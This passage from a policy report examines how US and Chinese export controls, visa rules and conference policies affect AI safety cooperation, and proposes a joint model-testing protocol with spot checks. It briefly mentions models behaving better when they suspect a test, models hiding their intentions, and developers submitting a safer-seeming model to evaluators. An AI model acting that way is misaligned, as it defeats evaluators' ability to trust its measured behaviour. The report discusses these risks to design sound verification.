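The boycott continued after the correction. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had kept its position. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the review process in earlier years said that many of his peers would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another was still undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places and faced different risks.

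NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count of its 2026 submissions by country, so the size of the effect is unknown. IJCAI, a general AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The China Computer Federation downgraded it from its A list to its B list, which counts against authors in Chinese promotions. Chinese researchers nevertheless sent IJCAI 2026 more than 4,000 papers, over 60 per cent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). Official disapproval evidently does not always keep authors away, but a lower rating is milder than a boycott, and IJCAI had no comparable dispute involving Huawei.

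Senior-level ties between NeurIPS and Chinese institutions survived. The 2026 organising committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu Tie-Yan, who heads a research institute in Beijing, would give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December, the first at the main venue by a serving scholar from a mainland Chinese university or institute. The invitation shows what the organisers want, but it is little evidence of how many Chinese students sent their papers elsewhere.

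The more lasting effect may be on Chinese conferences. Within weeks, national scientific bodies, including CAST, asked organisers how their conferences could become more competitive, according to one of the scientists involved. If the best Chinese safety work first appears at meetings few Americans attend, it will still be public, but fewer Americans will read it or argue with its authors.

### The nuclear laboratories

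Nuclear scientists have tried regular contact between laboratories that governments guard closely, which is closer to what AI safety researchers would need. In the mid-1990s the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began formal exchanges with Chinese nuclear institutes, including the academy that designs China's warheads. They discussed how to verify arms-control agreements, control nuclear exports, and guard and account for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to prevent theft. In July 1998 the two sides set up a joint demonstration at an institute in Beijing of equipment for securing and tracking these materials.

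The United States had added the Chinese weapons academy to the Entity List a year earlier, in June 1997, but the programme continued. A listing does not prohibit a government from running an exchange.

A spying scandal ended the programme. On 25 May 1999, a House committee under Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads. Later that year, scholars at Stanford criticised the report for errors and weak reasoning, but Congress restricted foreign visits to the laboratories and the exchanges stopped. The Cox Report may not have been the only cause. American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, which the United States said was a mistake, and China had suspended several official dialogues in response.

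Cooperation on guarding civilian nuclear material resumed the following decade, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. Contacts between weapons laboratories did not recover in the same way.

### When rivals share safety technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology. A central example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation.

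| Possible recipient | Period | Technology | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | basic | yes |
| China | 1990–99 | complex | no |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | complex | yes |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | complex | no |

Ding argues that the technology matters as well as the politics. A country can share a basic safety device by describing it. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about American weapon safeguards, partly so that the Soviets would hear. Soviet engineers could then build their own locks without learning anything about American warheads.

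Because a complex device is built into the weapon, explaining the device can reveal how the weapon works. The recipient also needs tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by working together and seldom write down. Scientists must therefore meet often and trust each other to avoid certain subjects. The directors of the American and Russian laboratories visited each other in 1992, and their governments agreed on exchanges about warhead safety in December 1994. The Chinese and American laboratories had only a few years of formal contact before 1999 and never progressed to such exchanges.

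Politics could explain much of this pattern without Ding's theory. Russia in the 1990s was poor and fairly friendly, and Washington feared that Russian weapons would go missing. Relations with China were worse after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. The Soviet case is the hardest to explain by politics alone, because Washington shared the idea of the locks at one of the most dangerous points of the Cold War. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but the distinction between telling a rival that something works and teaching the rival how to do it is useful for AI.

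Some AI safety ideas are basic in this sense. A developer can recommend that others test whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, and a competent laboratory can work out how to do it. Training a classifier that blocks attacks without ruining ordinary use is closer to the complex kind, because much depends on unpublished data and failed attempts. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar assessment in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They examine whether joint work would give a rival new capabilities or expose secrets, and consider shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements to be among the safer subjects.

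### Controls on people

Complex know-how moves with the people who have it, and both governments restrict those people. American employers applying for certain skilled-worker visas must state whether the job will require a deemed-export licence, so they have to think about export law before they hire. Prosecutions are rare, but academics remember them. In 2009 a court sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison, partly for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. Roth broke the stricter rules on military technology, so his case has little bearing on ordinary AI research, but it explains why university lawyers are careful.

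Visas matter as much to research exchange as export licences do. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to many Chinese graduate students and researchers whom it links to institutions supporting China's military. Visas for other countries can also be an obstacle. Many Chinese researchers with papers at IJCAI missed the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, and An Bo, the vice-chair of its programme committee, blamed this largely on strict German visa officers in Guangzhou.

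The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that US authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. According to the Journal, this was guidance, not a formal ban, and those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. Such guidance may be more effective than a licence requirement, because researchers cannot apply for an exemption from it and their safest response is to decline invitations.

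American academics describe similar caution. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that colleagues worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a large public university said he could hardly find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University any more. Publication data are consistent with these impressions. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million papers and found that US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that the field is splitting into two spheres, with Britain and Germany integrating with the United States but not China.

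Export controls may have contributed to the decline, since the peak came in the year that BIS listed Huawei, but other causes fit as well. The China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that mostly ended up targeting scholars of Chinese descent, ran from 2018 to 2022, and the pandemic closed China's borders for much of that time. The figures also cover AI in general, and joint work on safety, a small part of the field, could have followed a different path.

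### The forums that exist

Most AI safety exchange between the two countries takes place through a few international projects, and scientists usually take part as individuals. The largest is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and its advisory panel included nominees from both China and the United States. American scientists also contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, though Time magazine reported that China backed it and the American government declined to.

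The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 meeting of researchers from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tsinghua University. It lists research problems in three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and keeping control of them after release. It suggests that competitors can share some safety work without giving up much, as aircraft makers do. The participants agreed on what to study but left the research to each laboratory.

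The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and more private. Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua are among the senior scientists who have convened them since October 2023. Participants met in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025. The published statements are about policy, so writing them didn't require a licence. A participant who described an unpublished training method in conversation could have a legal problem, particularly if someone from a listed laboratory was present.

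Governments have done less. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but Washington limited the new version to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

### What publication leaves out

Nearly all of this exchange depends on work that researchers have published or intend to publish. The International AI Safety Report reviews mainly public evidence, and the Singapore Consensus is a public document. The exchange has continued through every round of the chip dispute because it relies on such work. The exclusion of published information from export controls probably protects more safety cooperation than any exemption written for safety could, because researchers publish so much.

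The exemption for published research covers only what is published, and a paper on a new safeguard usually describes just the method and the best results. An engineer adapting the safeguard to a different model also wants the code, the training data and the versions that failed. Companies leave these out mostly for commercial reasons, and academics often do so because tidying up code takes weeks. At the end of 2026, an American could probably share them privately with an unlisted Chinese laboratory without breaking the law, since the control list has no entry for frontier models. To share them with a listed laboratory, the American would have to publish everything, apply for a licence or go through a standards committee.

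Some safety research, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards, should not be made public, so the export-control exclusion for published research does not cover it. A university team may plan to publish a paper on such an attack but have to leave out the method.

Experiments on restricted models are the least likely to qualify for an exemption. If researchers in Shanghai and California wanted to test whether their countries' best unreleased models hide their intentions in the same way, each team would need access to the other's model, and possibly its weights. Both could publish the results freely, but the Chinese team might need an ordinary licence under the October draft, unless officials accepted the project as joint research. The American team would first have to persuade a developer that already refuses Chinese customers. Neither team could rule out a letter like the one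 Anthropic received in June, which for two weeks barred even the company's own foreign staff from using its models without a licence.

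## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In some of the cases so far, cooperation was lost because a rule forbade it. In others, people were afraid of breaking the rule and gave up something it allowed. The table labels the first kind "text" and the second "caution", and marks an effect as inferred where nobody has documented it.

| What was controlled, and by whom | Cooperation affected | Text or caution | How long | What reopened the channel |
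|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (US) and rare metals (China), since 2022 | none documented | – | mostly still in force | – |
| Affiliates of listed companies, US, 2025 | research exchange (inferred) | text | six weeks | trade truce, for now |
| Closed model weights, US, 2025 | shared evaluation (inferred) | text | never enforced, on the books for 22 months | change of administration |
| Two Anthropic models, US, June 2026 | shared evaluation, cyber defence | both | 18 days, longer for partners abroad | a repair and promises to the government |
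| New models for AISI, White House request, 2026 | shared evaluation | neither, only a request | a few weeks | reported reversal |
| TikTok's algorithm, China, 2020 | outside review of code | text | over five years | deal between the governments |
| AI technologies in the draft catalogue, China, 2026 | all three kinds (inferred) | text, if adopted | registration since 16 October | – |
| Intrusion software, Wassenaar members, 2013 | vulnerability reports | both | four years | written exemption |
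| Undisclosed software flaws, China, 2021 | incident reporting | text | still in force | – |
| Huawei staff as peer reviewers, US listing, 2019 | research exchange | caution | under three weeks | an answer from the government |
| Standards work with listed companies, US, 2019 | research exchange | both | up to five years | written exemptions |
| NeurIPS papers, US sanctions lists, 2026 | research exchange | caution | four days, but a boycott followed | correction, only partly |
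| Visits to nuclear laboratories, US Congress, 1999 | research exchange | text, after a spying scandal | never fully resumed | – |

The White House request, China's rule on software flaws, the NeurIPS policy and the limits on laboratory visits affected the same activities as export controls, although none of them was an export control.

How long a channel stayed closed seems to depend mostly on how many people had to agree to reopen it. IEEE needed an answer from only one government, and Lutnick could withdraw his own letter to Anthropic. Security researchers had to wait for the Wassenaar members to agree on new wording, and TikTok's algorithm needed the approval of two presidents. NeurIPS also fits this pattern, because the organisers could correct their handbook in four days but could not call off a boycott that Chinese scientific bodies had started. However, these cases all left a public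 record, so they would not include a laboratory that quietly stopped inviting Chinese visitors.

The documented losses fell on Americans, their allies, and Chinese scientists doing open research. No case shows an export control stopping a joint test of a frontier model by American and Chinese institutes, apparently because nobody had arranged one. The effect of the controls on such a test has to be inferred from the rules.

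### A joint test under both laws

Suppose an American company lets a Chinese institute test its best closed model, and the Chinese search company Baidu lets an American institute test ERNIE 5.0. Neither institute is on the Entity List or works for a military. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), ERNIE has more than two trillion parameters and Baidu has not published its weights. The October draft would therefore restrict it, and the exclusion for public technology, which covers Kimi K3, would not apply.

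In the table, "licensable" means the sender needs a licence, which officials may grant. The American column gives the rules in force in early December 2026.

| Step | American side sends, under US rules | Chinese side sends, under the October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | free | free |
| Reasoning logs | free, but unclear if they contain working attacks | unclear |
| Weights on the partner's machines | free | licensable, or prohibited if trained on core data |
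| Partner's staff examine the model at the developer's office | free | unclear |
| Findings | free | free if published, otherwise unclear if they describe attacks |
| Test methods and tools | free, but licensable for attack tools sent to a government body | free for most, licensable for flaw-finding tools, prohibited for self-changing malware |

BIS has long treated hosted access as a service, so the Chinese testers could send their prompts without a licence. The Commerce Department took the opposite view in June and never said it had been wrong. The Chinese draft explicitly excludes API access, so the American testers would have more legal certainty than their Chinese partners.

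**Reasoning logs.** The Chinese ministry did not mention logs, but it told journalists, in answers carried by CCTV News, that products made with the listed technologies fall outside the controls. A log is arguably a product of the model. But a rival can train on a large enough collection of logs, so an official worried about distillation could see the collection as a transfer of the technology. A few hundred logs for a safety test seem much easier to defend than a few million. In the American case, the difficulty is the occasional log that contains a new attack on real software.

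When BIS deleted its control on closed model weights in November, they fell into the residual class EAR99, which needs no licence for an unlisted Chinese recipient unless the sender knows of a forbidden use. An American company could therefore lawfully send its most valuable weights to an unlisted recipient in Beijing. No company is likely to do this, and BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter if one tried.

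Baidu would need a licence to send ERNIE's weights to the American institute, though an automatic licence might be enough if officials accepted the test as joint research. If the model had been trained on core data, it would be on the prohibited list. The draft also restricts models that are trained on "important data", a less sensitive category in Chinese law, and then offered as a service. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), the account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explains that this applies to models of any size. A small Chinese model could therefore need a licence even if its size and ranking would not require one.

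Baidu would probably have to register the loan already, since the temporary registration duty covers licensing technology for use abroad. MOFCOM lets an exporter put several technologies on one form if they go to the same recipient at the same time, so Baidu could register the weights and the testing tools together.

If a Chinese researcher examined the weights in California, that would be a deemed export, but the weights currently need no licence. In June the same visit would have needed one for the two Anthropic models. An American examining ERNIE in Beijing is harder to classify, because the ministry asks whether restricted technology leaves China, and the visitor would take home knowledge but no files. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, from the law firm Han Kun, describe two parallel Chinese regimes that only partly overlap, one under the catalogue and one under the Export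 Control Law. They also see regulators increasingly looking beyond a transaction's form and beyond changes of ownership. Baidu's lawyers would probably want to consult the ministry before the visit.

Both teams could publish their results, and each could privately tell the other's developer about an ordinary fault, such as a model behaving better when it suspects a test. Sharing is more restricted when the work involves hacking. An American tool that delivers attacks could go to a private Chinese company under the cybersecurity exception ACE, but not to a government institute. A Chinese tool that uses AI to find software flaws would need a licence to go to anyone abroad.

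If the Chinese institute were on the Entity List, as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is, the American side might need a licence for weights, visits by the institute's staff and any unpublished findings or tools. Only hosted queries, published work and some standards work would clearly need no licence.

Currently, the American rules would permit more of this test than the Chinese draft would, but American companies would still refuse most of it. The American permissions are also less secure. A Chinese developer can read the draft and see roughly which steps need a licence, whereas an American developer could spend three months arranging the test and then lose permission to run it in a single evening.

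### Arguments for controls

The best reason to control models is that a developer cannot restore a safeguard on a copy it no longer holds. BIS used this argument in 2025, and Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support it. A control on closed weights, if it works, keeps dangerous abilities behind filters that the developer can repair.

Restricting access to an American model probably does not keep its abilities out of other hands for long. CAISI put two leading Chinese open models six and eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability, so someone who cannot get the American model can download something similar within a year, though the gap in hacking may be wider. That delay is useful if defenders use the time to find and repair flaws. The June order removed much of this benefit by cutting off foreign defenders along with everyone else.

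Controls also give a government something to trade. The United States suspended the affiliates rule to get rare earths, and China's ministry has promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is a more valuable offer once exports need permission. Controls can also let a government share some technology while withholding the sensitive parts. Bucknall and colleagues, in their paper on safety research between rivals, note that a country with a lead may give technology away when this serves its interests, as the United States did with early nuclear locks.

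In AI the trade remains hypothetical, and bargaining could also do harm. If a government can get concessions in return for giving testers access, it has a reason to withhold that access until the other side makes them, even if the testing would make both sides safer.

The argument from clear lines, the most interesting of the three, is that a developer that knows exactly what it may not send can share everything else with confidence. The Chinese commentary makes this case well, arguing that officials had to break the controls down into measurable conditions, so companies no longer have to guess what the regulator wants. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed since the first draft to keep up with the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions.

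American experience partly supports this. IEEE let Huawei's reviewers back as soon as it knew what the law covered. But the same two lawyers say that companies now want clearer operating guidance, and the draft's test of whether a model ranks in the world's top ten is hardly clear. Clear rules also don't help much if they permit very little. For example, the draft clearly bans self-changing malware but seems to make no exception for defenders.

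### Arguments against them

The June order is the best evidence that a control can cut off safety work, because its text plainly covered AISI. The order lasted 18 days, AISI had already tested Fable 5 before release, and Chinese institutes lost nothing they had. But these facts are a weak defence of the order's design, since Commerce could easily have added a sentence exempting allied testers. Global Times quotes Chinese analysts who defend their own government's draft more broadly, saying it will not impede technological exchange because companies can still export restricted technologies lawfully. That may be enough for a commercial sale, but a tester who needs the model before its release date cannot wait indefinitely for a licence.

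The claim that controls increase suspicion is plausible but harder to prove. Bucknall and colleagues write that American chip controls have affected cooperation between the two governments on AI, and Xi's remark in Washington about not guarding against each other suggests that Beijing resents the controls. Yet the official talks continued through every new control. Scientists also kept working together, at least until recently. In the data Bucknall and colleagues use, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and remained so. But most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author, and the figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years are incomplete, so they cover only the first months of the chip dispute.

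I would put more weight on secrecy, if the report allowed itself a preference.

### What a safety exemption could cover

Anyone drafting an exemption would have to decide which safety work is harmless enough to share with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to answer that question, although they do not propose an exemption. For each of four areas, they ask whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other technology, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

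| Area | Main risks | Safer part |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking a claim about a model or data centre | inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a hidden backdoor lets a cheat pass | methods that researchers develop in the open |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | participants push rules that favour their own companies | writing down what both sides already know |
| Infrastructure: shared software and computers | a partner misuses the computers or tampers with the software | general testing software, such as AISI's Inspect |
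| Evaluations: measuring what a model can or will do | techniques for drawing out abilities, secrets about cyber defence | tests for false or biased answers |

They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise anyone to avoid the harder two. This is awkward for governments, because the evaluations they most want, tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, also reveal the most.

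The main objection to an exemption is that safety methods can make models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models both better behaved and more useful. Testing has the same problem. Evaluators found that telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some of their products. Even a good set of test questions can help a government that wants a dangerous model, because the results show whether its developers are making progress.

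Part of the answer is that a government should care about what a rival gains beyond what it could already read. Developers have published a great deal about training models with human feedback, so explaining the basic method to a Chinese laboratory would help it little, whereas sharing an unpublished technique for getting twice as many working exploits out of a model would help it a lot. The objection is therefore strong against a general exemption for "safety research" but much weaker against an exemption that lists what people may send. It remains strong for information about the causes of incidents, because the useful explanation may be the training recipe itself.

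Existing rules suggest several ways to write the exemption:

- **By purpose and recipient.** The 2017 cybersecurity exemption works this way. An AI version could cover information sent to the people responsible for a model so that they can test or repair it. It would need to apply to listed companies such as Z.ai too.
- **By named institute.** Each government could list a few bodies that may receive controlled material. Officials could check this easily, but an institute might pass what it learns to its country's military, and either government could strike a name off during a quarrel.
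- **By content.** The exemption could list test questions, scores, descriptions of a model's behaviour and indicators of an attack, and leave out weights, training recipes and unpublished techniques for drawing out abilities.
- **By emergency.** China's draft already offers automatic licences for restricted biomedical technology in a public health emergency. A clause for serious AI incidents could use much the same words.
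- **By type of research.** 商务部 (2025), the ministry's notice on rare-earth technology from October 2025, excludes basic scientific research as well as public technology. Neither the AI announcement nor the ministry's answers about it mention basic research. The rare-earth notice also punishes anyone who publishes controlled technology without permission, so it is a poor model in other respects.

An exemption defined by both content and purpose looks like the best starting point. A list of permitted content would address most of the objection about capabilities, and a purpose test would exclude brokers who want to sell flaws. Model weights could stay outside the exemption and go through licensing, with a deadline, since few developers would lend them anyway.

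The American version would also have to limit what BIS can require in a letter to a single company. Otherwise, a letter like Lutnick's could require a licence for tests that the regulation exempts. Even with an exemption, an American company would not have to open an account for a laboratory in Shanghai.

### Moving less technology

Some useful work needs no exemption from export controls because it sends hardly any technology across the border. Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and what information to share about each type. The new channel between Washington and Beijing lacks such an agreement. They also suggest common standards for protecting model weights, with each company keeping its own security measures confidential. Both governments would benefit, since a criminal group could steal weights from either country and use them against the other.

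The more ambitious option is for each side to test its own models by an agreed protocol and exchange the results. Both sides have material to start from. *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), a framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee (全国网络安全标准化技术委员会), has appendices on grading AI risks and on managing agents, in Chinese and English. It warns of automated cyberattacks and of models that improve themselves. NIST has draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Software need not be an obstacle, because testers anywhere can use AISI's Inspect.

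A test could then run as follows. The two institutes agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Each writes some secret questions and sends the other a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. On the day of the test, the institutes exchange the questions, and each developer runs them on its own machines while its national institute watches. The institutes then swap scores and a sample of the answers. The model weights stay on the developers' machines, and neither side sees the other's training methods.

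The obvious weakness is that each side marks its own work. Spot checks can catch some cheating. Suppose a developer has falsified a share *f* of its results and the foreign institute picks *k* of them at random for the developer to run again under observation. The chance of picking at least one false result is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If one result in 20 is false, 60 checks give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false result. Recognising it is harder, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so the institutes would have to repeat each question several times. Spot checks also would not catch a developer that submits a model that behaves more safely than the one it uses. Comparing the results with those from the public version, through hosted access, would help if there is one. Methods for proving which model produced a result are still at an early stage.

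The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues use as a comparison, dealt with a similar lack of trust. Countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The host could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Everyone knew in advance how much the visitors could see. A test protocol could limit questions and logs in the same way.

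Yuyuan Tantian argues in a commentary that the country with the best model doesn't have to be the only judge of its safety, because training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips and testing one takes far fewer. The comparison is correct, but even a tester with plenty of chips needs the developer's consent to examine a closed model.

The institutes could practise on Kimi K3, which both already have. If each ran the same protocol and got different scores, they would learn which differences come from their methods before they had to argue about whether anyone had cheated. They could probably do this without a licence from either government, as long as they left out the hacking tests.
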